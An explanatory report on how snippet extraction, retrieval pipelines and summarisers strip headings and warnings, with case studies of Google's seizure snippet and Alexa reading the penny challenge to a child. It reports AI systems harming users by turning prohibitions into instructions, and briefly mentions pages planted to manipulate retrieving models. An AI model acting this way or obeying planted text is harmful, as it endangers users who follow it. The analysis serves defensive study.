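# How answer extraction drops warnings and turns cautionary sources into harmful instructions

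## How answers are cut from pages and what gets lost

Search engines, voice assistants and chatbots answer many questions by taking text from documents. Some copy a sentence or a list word for word, while others give a few passages to a language model, which writes a new answer. Either way, the user gets a few lines instead of a page, and those lines can mean something different on their own. A page that warns people against an action usually has to describe the action. If a system takes the description without the warning, the user receives an instruction to do what the page's author advised against.

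A hypothetical page titled "Five ways to ruin a cast-iron pan" has a numbered list that begins with "Soak it overnight". Someone asks a search engine "how do I clean a cast-iron pan?" and gets the answer "Soak it overnight". The author listed soaking as a way to rust a pan, but the answer leaves out the title, which shows that every item on the list is something to avoid.

A passage's *frame* is the surrounding text that tells a reader how to interpret it, such as a heading, negation, warning, attribution or condition. Systems commonly produce answers in three ways, and how they lose the frame depends on which one they use.

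### Copying a passage

The most familiar copied answer is Google's featured snippet, launched in January 2014, which shows an extract from one web page in a box above the ordinary results. According to Google's help pages, the box appears when "specific passages" on a page can answer the question, and automated systems pick the passage. Site owners can block snippets, but Google's *Featured snippets and your website* says they cannot nominate a page for one. Clicking the box scrolls the browser to the quoted section, so a user checking the answer may well land below the heading. Google's voice products also read snippets aloud, and the listener hears only the snippet and the name of its source.

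Google says only in general terms that it chooses passages by how well they answer the request and how helpful they are. Academic work defines the problem much more explicitly. In extractive question answering, a system receives a question and a passage and must return the part of the passage that answers the question. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) supplied the standard training material, with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each answered by a segment of the accompanying passage.

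A classic model for this task comes from Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. For each word in the passage the model estimates the probability that the answer starts there, and separately the probability that the answer ends there. It then returns the span from word *k* to word *l*, with *k* no later than *l*, that has the highest value of

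p_start(*k*) × p_end(*l*).

Suppose the passage is the pan page, including its title. With made-up figures, the model might give "Soak" a start probability of 0.60 and "overnight" an end probability of 0.70. It multiplies the two, so "Soak it overnight" scores 0.42. A longer answer that began with the title would have to start at "Five". If "Five" has a start probability of 0.02 and the answer still ends at "overnight", it scores 0.014, one-thirtieth as much. Start probabilities across a passage add up to one, so any increase for "Five" has to come from other words, most likely "Soak". The formula has no term that raises an answer's score for including the sentence that governs the span.

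Later models kept the idea. *BERT* (2018), which introduced a language model that many question-answering systems then built on, adds a start score to an end score, which ranks the spans in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. *R2-D2* (2021) multiplies four probabilities, including one for whether the passage contains an answer. It also bars the words of the title from the answer. That rule is sensible for encyclopedia articles, since a title such as "Cast-iron cookware" is rarely the answer to a reader's question. On the pan page, it would prevent the model from quoting the title, which gives the correct frame.

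These models read the whole passage before they score any word in it, so a title within the passage could in principle lower the score of everything beneath it. Whether it does depends on the model's training, and the training material gives little reason to expect it. Encyclopedia articles seldom list things to avoid, and BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia with its lists, tables and headers removed. BERT can decline to answer when a "no answer" score beats the best span's score by a set margin, but it learned to do this from passages that lack an answer, rather than passages whose author rejects the answer.

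The way people mark correct answers matters too. In *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), annotators at Google matched real search queries to Wikipedia pages and marked the smallest block of the page, usually a paragraph, with all the information needed to infer the answer. A careful annotator could have taken that to include the heading. But when four experts later judged whether the marked answers were right, they saw only the question and the extracted block. Given the pan question and "Soak it overnight", they would have needed to know about rust to spot the mistake. The filters that selected queries also excluded most questions beginning with "how to", where a reversed answer becomes a reversed instruction.

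The models described above are published research models and may differ from what runs inside Google's products. But Google described a related weakness in its own system in a 2018 post. It explained that searches for whether reptiles are good pets and whether they are bad pets produced contradictory snippets, because its systems sometimes favour text "strongly aligned with what was asked". Google also cited an outside test that found featured snippets and similar formats 97.4 percent accurate, so the failures are a small share of a very large number of answers.

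### Retrieving chunks and writing from them

Most newer systems write their answers, usually by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and their version shows most of the steps.

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into short pieces called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million separate chunks of 100 words each. A model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts on similar subjects have embeddings that lie close together. When a question arrives, the system makes an embedding of it too. To compare this with a stored embedding, the system multiplies the two lists number by number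 and adds up the results. It then fetches the chunks with the highest totals. Lewis and colleagues fetched five or ten chunks per question in training. A second model receives the question joined to the retrieved text and writes the answer.

Many systems add a reranker between fetching and writing, a model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages by relevance. It usually judges relevance better than comparing embeddings does, but it is slower, so it works on a shortlist. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline that passes only the top five chunks after reranking to the model that writes the answer.

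The pan page can lose its title at the first step, if the cut falls between the title and the list. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, note that cutting at a fixed length "severs content mid-thought", and that in a conventional pipeline a chunk's embedding reflects nothing of the document around it. The list of ways to ruin a pan then goes into the index as a list of things to do with a pan. Retrieval won't correct this, because closeness between embeddings mainly measures whether two texts are about the same subject, and the question and the list are. A reranker could identify a passage as a warning, but only if the chunk it receives contains the warning.

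Discarding very short chunks of text can also remove warnings. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested chunks of 80 to 140 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and discarded any chunk shorter than about 20. When a text is cut at a fixed length, the short leftover chunk comes from the end, where caveats often appear. The experimenters checked whether the correct answer survived the cutting, but not whether the text qualifying that answer did. Checks for qualifying text seem to be rare.

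At the last step, the writing model typically gets a prompt like the one in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026): "Based on the following context, answer the question." If the context is a bare list headed by "Soak it overnight", a model that follows the prompt will recommend soaking. But the model may also give a better answer than the context supports. Lewis and colleagues found that on one set of questions their system still answered correctly 11.8 percent of the time when none of the retrieved text contained the answer, because the writing model had learned some facts in training. A current model has very likely learned that bare cast iron rusts. It's less safe to count on that for an obscure drug interaction, or for a company's internal procedure that was never in any model's training data.

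*ChunkRank* (2026) points out that documents are still split into chunks even though some models now accept ten million tokens, enough to read whole books at once, partly because cost rises with length. Builders can store headings and authorship with each chunk, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises, but this helps only if the model writing the answer receives the stored heading.

Google's AI Overviews, the answers that a language model writes at the top of the results page, also work this way. Google (2026) announced a guide for website owners in May that describes the feature as RAG over its search index, with an extra step in which the model issues several related queries of its own. Google says owners needn't break their pages into small pieces, because its systems can handle several topics on one page and "show the relevant piece to users". But "Soak it overnight" is a relevant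 piece of the pan page, so finding a relevant piece doesn't ensure that the answer keeps the page's warning. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* promises information "backed up by top web results", and the pan answer would meet that standard if it were taken literally. Google also warns users, in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that the feature "can and will make mistakes".

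### Summarising

A summariser shortens a document it already has. Extractive summarisers select whole sentences or clauses, and abstractive ones write new text. People have tended to regard extractive summarisers as safe because they can't make anything up.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) tested that belief in *Extractive is not Faithful*. They ran 16 extractive systems on 100 news articles and had annotators check the 1,600 summaries for five kinds of problem. In a summary of an article about an expedition to clear rubbish from Mount Everest, one system placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". Both phrases appear in the article, but the climbers died trying to reach the summit.

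Annotators found at least one problem in 30.3 percent of the summaries. Most were words such as "he" or "but" with nothing to refer back to, which are more likely to confuse readers than deceive them. False connections like the Everest one appeared in 1.1 percent of summaries, words that pointed to the wrong thing in 3.9 percent, and other misleading problems in 4.9 percent. Copying still compares well with rewriting, since earlier studies found about 30 and 42 percent of abstractive summaries from the same news collection unfaithful. Of the 16 systems, the two with the most problems were reference systems built to pick whatever text overlapped most with a human-written summary. A system that copied the first three sentences of each article had the fewest, because opening sentences usually follow from one another.

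### Four kinds of lost frame

The pan can illustrate the main kinds. All the wording here is invented.

| Kind of frame | On the page | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heading that negates a list | "Five ways to ruin a cast-iron pan: 1. Soak it overnight." | "Soak it overnight." |
| Warning after the passage | "Soak it in vinegar until the rust lifts. After an hour the acid starts on the iron." | "Soak it in vinegar until the rust lifts." |
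| Attribution or joke | "'Put it in the dishwasher,' says my uncle, who has wrecked three pans." | "Put it in the dishwasher." |
| Qualifier | "Cast iron can soak overnight if it has an enamel coating." | "Cast iron can soak overnight." |

Losing a heading can do the most damage, because one heading may govern twenty items and dropping it reverses the meaning of them all. The heading also tends to be separate from the list in the page's code. A warning that comes after the passage is easy to lose because the answer already looks complete before the warning begins. Jokes and second-hand claims are difficult because they may contain no "not" or "never" for a system to look for. Human readers notice a quoted person's track record, the tone of the piece and the kind of site, but a copied sentence preserves very little of that context.

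Unlike other kinds of lost text, a dropped qualifier leaves an answer that is still true for some people, here the owners of enamelled pans. That makes the error harder to spot and easier to excuse. But the harm can be as bad as that of a full reversal, for example when the answer gives a drug dose that suits adults but not children.

### Matching the words and keeping the meaning

An answer can match its source word for word and still reverse its meaning by omitting text that carries part of that meaning. Checking each sentence of the answer against the source doesn't catch this, because the check covers only what the answer contains. The pan answer passes because every word of it is on the page, in the right order, and a link to the page would be a correct citation.

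Software that compares meanings instead of words can fail in the same way if it checks one sentence at a time. Zhang and colleagues tried two such checkers, FactCC and DAE, on their 1,600 summaries. The correlation with the annotators' overall judgments was 0.11 for one and 0.05 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Their own checker, which looks for dangling references, missing neighbouring sentences and shifts in tone, reached 0.54. That is much better but still far from dependable, and they tested it mainly on news.

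This failure is easy to confuse with hallucination, in which a model produces content that has no basis in its sources. Checking an answer against its source is a good remedy for hallucination, and quoting the source is a better one. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) accept that a quotes-only system is less likely to hallucinate, but give a counterexample in which Google presented a list of what not to do during a seizure as advice. Keeping a system closer to its sources may therefore reduce invented content without preventing the loss of such warnings.

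Losing a warning this way is also different from an attack. Henderson and colleagues also describe websites whose owners plant text to manipulate any language model that retrieves it, including one that a researcher built to extract a user's earlier conversation. In those cases the page is malicious, and a system can defend itself by distrusting the source. The pan page's author was honest, knew the subject and gave the warning in the largest type on the page. A filter for malicious or unreliable sites would correctly let that page through.

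## The Google snippet that listed what not to do in a seizure

In October 2021, a Google search for "had a seizure now what" returned a featured snippet from University of Utah Health that listed several actions: hold the person down, put something in their mouth, give CPR, and offer food or water. On the hospital's page, the list appeared under a heading that warned readers not to do these things. Google copied the list without the heading, so the hospital appeared to recommend them.

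The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, gives nearly the same four warnings today. This is how the snippet compares with CDC's *First Aid for Seizures*:

| Action in the snippet | CDC's advice | CDC's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the person down | Don't hold them down or stop their movements | It could injure them or you |
| Put something in their mouth | Don't put anything in their mouth | It can hurt their teeth or jaw |
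| Give CPR | Don't give rescue breaths while the seizure lasts | Breathing usually restarts by itself afterwards |
| Offer food or water | Don't offer either until they are fully alert | It isn't necessary and they could choke |

The advice on CPR depends on timing. Red Cross guidelines from 2020 tell rescuers to check the person's breathing once the seizure has ended, and to start CPR if it is abnormal. So a rescuer who has learned only "no CPR" could also make a mistake.

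Two items in the snippet still contained clues to the missing heading. The item about the mouth mentioned injuries to the teeth or jaw, which would be odd in a recommendation. The item about food and water had an "until" clause about the person becoming alert. That clause makes sense after "do not give", but after "give" it becomes an instruction to feed someone who is barely conscious and stop when they wake up. A reader with time to think might notice that something was wrong, but someone helping a relative during a seizure probably wouldn't.

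According to one report, a Google Home speaker also read the list aloud as the hospital's advice. A listener can't scroll up a page to check the context. The same problem came up two months later, when Amazon's Alexa read out a warning about a dangerous "penny challenge" as a dare.

The university then changed its page, and the snippet disappeared. The original page was correct, and anyone who read it from the top would have understood it, but the university had to rewrite it because Google had copied it badly.

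### Why the heading stayed behind

The way web pages are built may explain how this snippet went wrong. In a page's code, a list is usually a container that holds the items, and its heading sits outside, just before it. People see the two together in a browser, but nothing in the code marks the heading as reversing the meaning of the items. A program that selects the list gets a complete set of items without the heading.

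In English, the verb has the same form in "hold the person down" and "do not hold the person down", so a list of prohibitions with its heading removed looks exactly like a list of steps. The extract would at least have sounded strange as an answer if the heading had been "Mistakes people make" and the items had read "Holding the person down" and "Putting something in their mouth".

The wording of the search probably mattered too, because "now what" is a request for the next steps. Nozzle, a company that tracks search rankings, has observed that Google tends to show numbered lists when a query implies that someone wants the steps of a task.

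Nozzle made that observation about a much less dangerous snippet. A search for "How to make the best risotto" returned a list from the food magazine *Bon Appétit*. The list's subtitle said it covered the eight most common mistakes so that readers could avoid them, and the page crossed out each numbered item. Google's snippet left out both the subtitle and the strikethrough and presented the mistakes as the method, the same failure as in the seizure snippet.

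Nozzle advised website owners to use more numbered lists, because Google favours them. That is sensible if the aim is to appear in the snippet box, but it also gives publishers a reason to use the format that is easiest to extract without its heading.

Google's system sometimes includes text from around a passage, but not always the right text. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Featured Snippets Go Wrong, Consider Using data-nosnippet* (2023) describes a snippet from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, that appeared under the heading "Advertisement". A user asked whether Google had started selling the space, but Google confirmed that its system had accidentally picked up the word from a label on the Mayo Clinic's page. A program therefore has to find the nearest text that looks like a heading and also work out whether it applies to the passage. Methods for attaching headings automatically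 are designed to do this.

### How often first-aid answers lost their warnings

The seizure snippet became known because someone noticed and shared it. About a year later, Birkun and Gautam looked for such problems systematically for their paper *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*. Between 28 December 2022 and 9 January 2023, they ran ten Google searches asking what to do, or how to help, in cases of bleeding, chest pain, choking, stopped breathing and seizures. They collected featured snippets and the similar answers under "People also ask". Only 27 of the 98 items were distinct answers that addressed the question for adults. The two researchers separately checked each answer and its source page against the Red Cross guidelines.

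Six of the 27 answers were about seizures. Five of their six source pages warned against forcing anything between the person's teeth, but only one answer included that warning. Three pages and one answer warned against restraining the person. All six pages included advice to call an ambulance if needed, but no answer fully included it.

The answers preserved instructions to do something more often than prohibitions. The checklist includes five actions to take during a seizure: laying the person down, moving objects away, padding the head, removing glasses and loosening clothing. The source pages contained 16 complete instances of these, and the answers contained 12. The checklist also has three prohibitions, against moving the person unnecessarily, restraining them and forcing anything between their teeth. The pages contained 10 complete instances of these, and the answers contained 2.

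Six answers are too few to show that being a prohibition makes advice more likely to be left out. The advice to call an ambulance isn't a prohibition, and it was left out most often. Each sentence's position on the page may explain much of the difference. Most of the errors were also omissions, which are less dangerous than reversals, since an answer that doesn't mention the mouth is better than one that tells people to put something in it. But a bystander who believes the myth that someone having a seizure can swallow their tongue needs the warning, and most of these answers omitted it.

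Birkun and Gautam also found that 18 of the 27 answers contained instructions that contradicted the guidelines or were unsuitable for an untrained person. That count includes some instructions on which health authorities disagree. For example, they list rolling a person onto their side during a seizure as harmful. The CDC recommends doing this, but the Red Cross checklist reserves it for after the seizure.

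They proposed that search engines show first-aid answers written by experts instead of generating them automatically. That would have prevented the seizure snippet, because an expert writing the answer would not leave out "do not" four times. This approach is practical for a few dozen common emergencies, but much less so for the many other questions where a lost heading could hurt someone.

### Google's rules and its 2022 changes

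Under Google's policy, featured snippets on matters of public interest, including medicine, shouldn't contradict well-established or expert consensus. Google's systems are meant to block snippets that break the rules, and it also relies on users to report them through a feedback link below the snippet. The policy doesn't apply to ordinary search listings. The seizure snippet broke the policy even though the page it came from agreed with the experts.

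Google stops showing featured snippets from a website if many of that site's snippets break the rules. The policy doesn't distinguish between a site that publishes bad advice and one that Google has quoted badly. Under a literal reading of the policy, a hospital that publishes careful advice could lose all its snippets because Google kept dropping its headings.

In August 2022 Google announced two improvements to snippets. The first was a consensus check for callouts, the words or phrases shown in larger type above some extracts. A language model called MUM would now check whether a callout agreed with other high-quality pages. Google's example was the time sunlight takes to reach the Earth, 8⅓ minutes. The second was better detection of questions with a false premise, such as "when did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", which Google had answered with the correct date of Lincoln's death.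 Google said it now showed snippets for such questions 40 percent less often.

Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search at Google, acknowledged to reporters that neither would have fixed the seizure snippet, according to Robertson in *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln*. He said that case was about making sure Google's algorithms "appropriately extract enough of the context", and that the company was still working on improvements that could prevent similar problems.

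The new checks would miss this snippet. The question had no false premise, since the person had had a seizure. A consensus check works best on a short fact that can be compared across pages, and a list of actions isn't a single fact. Even if Google had extended the check to whole lists, a program that matched phrases but ignored negations would have found much apparent agreement, because most good pages on seizures contain phrases like "put anything in their mouth" and "hold the person down".

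A search that Gizmodo tried at the time shows another limit of fact-checking. *Google Realizes It Needs to Do More to Fight Misinformation in Searches* reports that when asked "can I remove a tick with my teeth?", Google first answered with the CDC's advice to "pull upward with steady, even pressure". The advice is correct, and any number of medical sources would confirm it, but the CDC was describing how to use a tool such as tweezers. With the tool left out, the answer to this question reads as encouragement to use one's teeth.

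The problem also affects the short descriptions under ordinary search results. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked into these after Google misrepresented its article about the size of a London march in September 2025. The article gave a police estimate of 110,000 to 150,000 people, but Google's description used text from deep in the article, which made the march seem to be about the Iraq war and to have drawn more than a million. In *Google Search is vandalising the internet. Here's how* (2025), Full Fact reports a small survey of its recent fact checks, in which 10 to 15 percent of searches produced text suggesting it had reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated from its own traffic that this misinforms millions of people a year. Full Fact has a grievance against Google and its survey was informal, so the percentage is rough. But a fact check has to repeat the claim it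 rejects, just as a first-aid page has to name the dangerous action, so both are easy to misquote.

Full Fact labels its articles with ClaimReview, a data format that lets software read what someone claimed and what the fact-checkers concluded. The labels supplied the missing context, but they no longer helped because Google had dropped support for the format. Google told Full Fact that when its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context", it uses those cases to improve.

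### What publishers can block

A publisher who doesn't want to wait for Google to improve can restrict what Google quotes. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* describes three settings for this, all of which go in a web page's code. Since 2026 there has also been a separate switch for AI answers.

| Control | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| `nosnippet` | All text extracts from the page, and its direct use in AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search | The page's ordinary search listing also loses its description |
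| `data-nosnippet` | Extracts from the parts of the page that the publisher marks | Searchers can't see those parts, including any warnings in them |
| `max-snippet` | Extracts longer than a chosen number of characters, including what AI Overviews and AI Mode can use directly | Shorter descriptions, with no guarantee of avoiding the featured box |
| AI opt-out in Search Console | Use of a whole site in AI Overviews and AI Mode | No visits from those features |

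`nosnippet` is the only one of the three page settings that guarantees a page will never appear as a featured snippet. It has a serious drawback for a hospital, though, because the page can still appear in the results but without any text to show that it answers the question. People may then click on a worse source that does have a description.

`data-nosnippet` is more precise. The University of Utah could have put it around the list of prohibitions, and Google would then have had to quote something else, most likely the list of things to do. That would have prevented the reversal, but it would also have hidden the warning about the mouth from everyone who read only the snippet. If the marked section lacks a closing tag, everything after it on the page also disappears from snippets. Google can still use information in a marked section if the site also supplies it as structured data, a machine-readable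 summary of the page's contents.

`max-snippet` works less directly. A featured snippet appears only if there is enough text to make a useful one, so a low limit makes it less likely. But the minimum length varies with the language, the device and the information, and Google tells site owners to keep lowering the limit until the snippet disappears. Limiting length also doesn't protect meaning. Google's documentation gives 20 characters as an example, and "Soak it overnight", from the cast-iron pan page, would fit because it has 17. A tight limit could even cut off a warning that a longer extract would have included.

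The newest control came out of a dispute about money and traffic. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give publishers effective control over how their content is used in generative AI. The same day, Google began testing an opt-out in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. According to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026), Google promised not to use a site's choice as a ranking signal in the rest of search. The main obligations took effect on 3 December 2026.

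Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*, reported that the switch had reached site owners worldwide by 1 September. Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative Al Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, reported that Google added figures for clicks from its AI features three months later. Site owners can now see roughly how many visits they would lose by opting out.

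The switch covers whole sites, however, so a hospital worried about its seizure page would have to withdraw every other page too. Some of the more than 2.5 billion people who use AI Overviews each month would then get their first-aid advice from other sources. The CMA has given Google until 3 March 2027 to offer control over individual pages. The switch also has no effect on ordinary featured snippets, where the seizure list appeared.

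The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to take reasonable steps to attribute content "clearly and accurately". Attribution won't necessarily help a publisher whose meaning Google has reversed. The seizure snippet credited the right hospital, which probably made the bad advice more convincing.

### Putting the warning in every item

Publishers can also protect a warning without losing visibility by repeating it in each list item. In CDC's list of things to avoid, each item starts with "Don't" and most are followed by a reason, so anyone who copies a single item, or all four without the heading, still gets a warning.

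Many hospital pages put the warning only in the line above the list. In AdventHealth's *How To Help Someone Having a Seizure*, that line ends with "you shouldn't:" and the four items below it begin "Administer CPR", "Hold the person down", "Offer food or water" and "Put anything in their mouth". If Google copied the list without the introductory line, it would recreate the 2021 snippet almost exactly. Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, likewise puts "Do NOT:" above a list of bare actions. Neither hospital has made an error, because writers learn to put shared words in the introduction to avoid repeating them, and this works well for someone reading the whole page.

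University of Utah Health now has a page, *How to Recognize the Signs of an Epileptic Seizure*, that avoids the problem, though it may not be the one Google quoted in 2021. "Do not put anything in the person's mouth" is the second of its five instructions, between rolling the person onto their side and loosening their clothing, so an extract of the list would include the warning. But the page has only one of the four original warnings, leaving out those about restraint, food and rescue breaths.

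Repeating "don't" in each item preserves the warning when a program copies whole items. It helps less if a language model condenses the list into a new sentence, or if the software gives too little weight to the word "not".

People can also forget a negation they have read. In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) showed younger and older adults health claims marked as true or false, some once and others three times. Half an hour later, repeated warnings had helped older adults remember which claims were false. But after three days, older adults were more likely to remember a false claim as true if they had seen it marked false three times rather than once. The researchers' explanation was that repetition had made the claim familiar, while memory of its source and label had faded.

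This is a human version of the lost heading, and it led to popular advice never to repeat a myth in order to correct it. A hospital following that advice would drop the list of prohibitions and give only the things to do. Later studies mostly don't support going that far. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The role of familiarity in correcting inaccurate information*, found that people over 65 were worse at retaining a correction over time, which fits the earlier result. But corrections still left people believing the myths less than they had at the start, and the effects of more detailed explanations lasted longer. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, ran three experiments with 1,718 participants, using false claims that people were unlikely to have heard. A week later, those who had read the corrections generally held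 no stronger misconceptions than people who had never seen the claims.

None of these experiments tested first-aid instructions, and remembering that a claim is false isn't quite the same as remembering not to do something in an emergency. Still, their results support CDC's way of writing over both alternatives. A page can safely name the dangerous action if the "don't" is attached to it and a reason follows. "This can hurt their teeth or jaw" gives readers something to remember besides the action, and gives anyone who sees the warning out of context a second way to recognise it.

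## Alexa's penny challenge: a warning to parents read out as a dare

In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl said "Tell me a challenge to do" to her family's Amazon Echo, a smart speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa. She had been copying exercises from a physical education teacher on YouTube, such as rolling over while holding a shoe on one foot, and wanted another. Alexa said it had found something on the web. It cited ourcommunitynow.com, a community news site, and told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs.

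A coin across live prongs can cause a violent shock or start a fire. Rumpf reports in *Amazon Hastily Reprograms Alexa After Device Tries to Electrocute 10-Year-Old Girl* that the girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, was in the room and yelled "No, Alexa, no!" Livdahl said her daughter was too smart to try it.

The technology site 9to5Mac found that Alexa had taken the words from an article warning parents about the dare, which had spread on TikTok almost two years earlier.

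### The warning came two sentences later

Fatherly's *Alexa Told A Kid To Stick A Penny in a Live Plug* reproduces the key passage from a HuffPost report. With the headline added, the article and the answer compare like this:

| On the page | Purpose | In Alexa's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: "Watch Out, Parents—the Viral 'Outlet Challenge' Has Kids Doing the Unthinkable!" | Presents the whole article as a warning | No |
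| "The challenge is simple:", followed by the steps with the charger and the penny | Describes the dare | Yes |
| A remark that the sparks are "supposed to be cool enough to win you instant internet fame" | Mocks the reason for doing it | No |
| "(Obviously, do NOT attempt this!)" | Tells readers not to do it | No |

The seizure snippet left out a heading above the extracted text, while Alexa's answer left out a headline above the text and a warning below it. It is natural to put the warning last, because "do NOT attempt this" needs something for "this" to refer to.

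Amazon didn't say what kind of system chose the sentence. But the answer was exactly one sentence long, and Alexa researchers were then working on a method called answer sentence selection. The software splits web pages into sentences, scores each one on how likely it is to answer the question, and returns the highest-scoring one. Han, Soldaini and Moschitti (2021), in *Modeling Context in Answer Sentence Selection Systems on a Latency Budget*, explain that such models traditionally score each sentence without the rest of its page, to save time. A model of that kind would have received only the girl's request and the penny sentence.

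Some newer models also read the neighbouring sentences. The model in *Context-based Transformer Models for Answer Sentence Selection* (Lauriola and Moschitti, 2020) reads one sentence on each side. The paper's example is "She was born in 1986", which answers a question about Lady Gaga only if the sentence before it names her. Han and colleagues tried up to three sentences on each side but settled on one because adding more improved results little for the extra computation. On one set of questions, adding the two neighbours raised the share with a correct top answer from 59.6 to 65.3 percent.

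With one neighbouring sentence on each side, the model's input from the penny article would have ended at the remark about sparks. That remark might even have made the sentence look like a better answer, since a program that missed the sarcasm would have treated it as a promise of internet fame. With two neighbouring sentences on each side, the input would have included the warning.

The tests gave the researchers little reason to look that far. The questions behind those percentages came from Natural Questions, which had filtered out most "how to" queries, so they probably included few cases where the text later warned against following the answer. Two years later, *Context-Aware Transformer Pre-Training for Answer Sentence Selection* (2023) still defined local context as the sentences immediately before and after the answer.

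A wider window might not have been enough either. These models use the neighbouring sentences only to help choose the answer, and the user still gets a single sentence. Lauriola and Moschitti kept answers to one sentence because a whole paragraph often contains too much irrelevant information, which is a reasonable concern for a simple question such as when Lady Gaga was born. To reject the penny sentence, the model would also have needed to learn that a nearby warning makes an otherwise good answer unacceptable.

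Including any fixed number of neighbouring sentences will also fail on some pages. *Ridiculously Stupid 'Outlet Challenge' Is Parents' Newest Nightmare*, an article about the same craze from the radio station 92.9 NIN, puts "(DO NOT TRY THIS)" just before the description. The penny doesn't appear until three sentences later, so an extract with that sentence and two more on each side would still omit the warning. But the article describes what "a person" does instead of addressing the reader, so the extract would at least sound like a report about somebody else.

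### What the headline could have added

The headline of the article Alexa quoted applies to every sentence below it. Reading out "Watch Out, Parents" would have been enough to show that the author wasn't recommending the dare.

Lauriola and Moschitti used information from the whole document, including its title, to identify the subject. In their example, a question asks about a film role, and the title shows which film a sentence is about. They represented the document as a count of its words, regardless of order. Such a count can show that "not" occurs on the page, without showing what it applies to.

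Han and colleagues instead picked extra sentences from anywhere on the page. One version scored each sentence by how many words and short phrases it shared with the question and the candidate answer. For the penny article, a hand count gives:

- headline: three matches ("the", "outlet" and "challenge")
- remark about sparks: two matches ("the" and "to")
- warning: one match ("do")

The headline would have had a reasonable chance of being selected if the system treated it as a sentence. The warning would have ranked last of the three because it repeats none of the words that identify the dare. A version that compared embeddings performed better overall, but it would probably have ranked the warning low too, for the same reason.

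Even with the headline, a program would have to recognize that "Watch Out, Parents" presents the instructions below it as a warning. The headline contains no "not" or "never" to search for, so the program would need to be trained to judge whether a source endorses what it describes.

### Why the sentence matched the request

The missing warning explains why nothing stopped the answer, and the girl's request helps explain why Alexa chose this sentence. By "challenge" she meant an exercise or a game, while the article's author meant a viral dare. The sentence began with "The challenge is simple" and continued with two instructions, so it matched her request for something to do in both wording and form. A sentence about fire departments issuing warnings would have matched much less closely.

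Nothing in the sentence sounds violent, either. *Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems* (Mei, Kabir et al., 2022) calls text "covertly unsafe" if it would injure someone who followed it but contains no openly violent language. Its examples include "pour water on a grease fire" and a device that responds to a child's request for a fun challenge with one that involves rubbing salt and ice on the skin. A filter for violent words would let all of these through.

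Mei and colleagues suggest retrieving the context of a search result, especially whether the source is satirical or tends towards dangerous content. That would help with some pages, but this page's author was serious and opposed the dare. The site may have been a poor source. PhoneArena's *Kids and the potentially lethal Penny challenge* reports that the site named no staff and seemed to copy most of its stories, including one of PhoneArena's own. Blocking the site might have prevented this answer, but Children's Hospital of Philadelphia also described how the dare works in order to warn people about it, and a sensible filter would not block a children's hospital.

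Alexa didn't need the web for this request, since almost any safe game would have worked. When a reporter asked Google Assistant for a challenge, it suggested inventing a national holiday, among other things. The suggestions seemed custom-written, according to Gizmodo's *Alexa Told a 10-Year-Old Girl to Play With a Live Wall Outlet*.

### What a spoken answer leaves out

*Penny Challenge* (Hamilton, 2021) transcribes a screenshot that Livdahl posted from the Alexa app. The screenshot shows the answer with a link to "learn more" on the source's website. The family could have found the headline that way, but only by opening an app on a phone after the speaker had already given the instruction. The girl heard one answer and the name of a website she probably didn't know.

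She also heard "According to", which correctly named the source but made it sound as if the site recommended the dare. Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* argues that introducing the answer as something "found on the web" doesn't absolve Amazon. A ten-year-old might not take that phrase as a reason to doubt the answer.

Her age also matters because a child might not be able to supply the missing warning. The author was writing for parents, and used the word "Obviously" in the warning on the assumption that they already knew what a coin does to a live plug. An adult who heard only the extract could rely on that knowledge, but a child might not have it. Children are also much more likely than adults to treat chatbots as if they were human, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI chatbots have shown they have an empathy gap*, a summary of research by Nomisha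 Kurian. Much of that research concerns chatbots and friendly-looking robots, so it may apply less strongly to a speaker reading out a quotation.

Le, Huang and colleagues (2021) found in *SkillBot* that parents often didn't turn on parental controls on Alexa devices. Livdahl's Echo was a gift that the family used mostly as a timer and for songs and podcasts, and she decided to enable its kids mode only after the incident.

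### Amazon fixed the answer

Amazon told the BBC that it had updated Alexa so that it wouldn't recommend such an activity again, according to Boing Boing's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to electrocute herself* (2021). In a statement to CNN, Amazon said it would keep improving its systems to help prevent similar responses. The company didn't explain the cause or say what it had changed.

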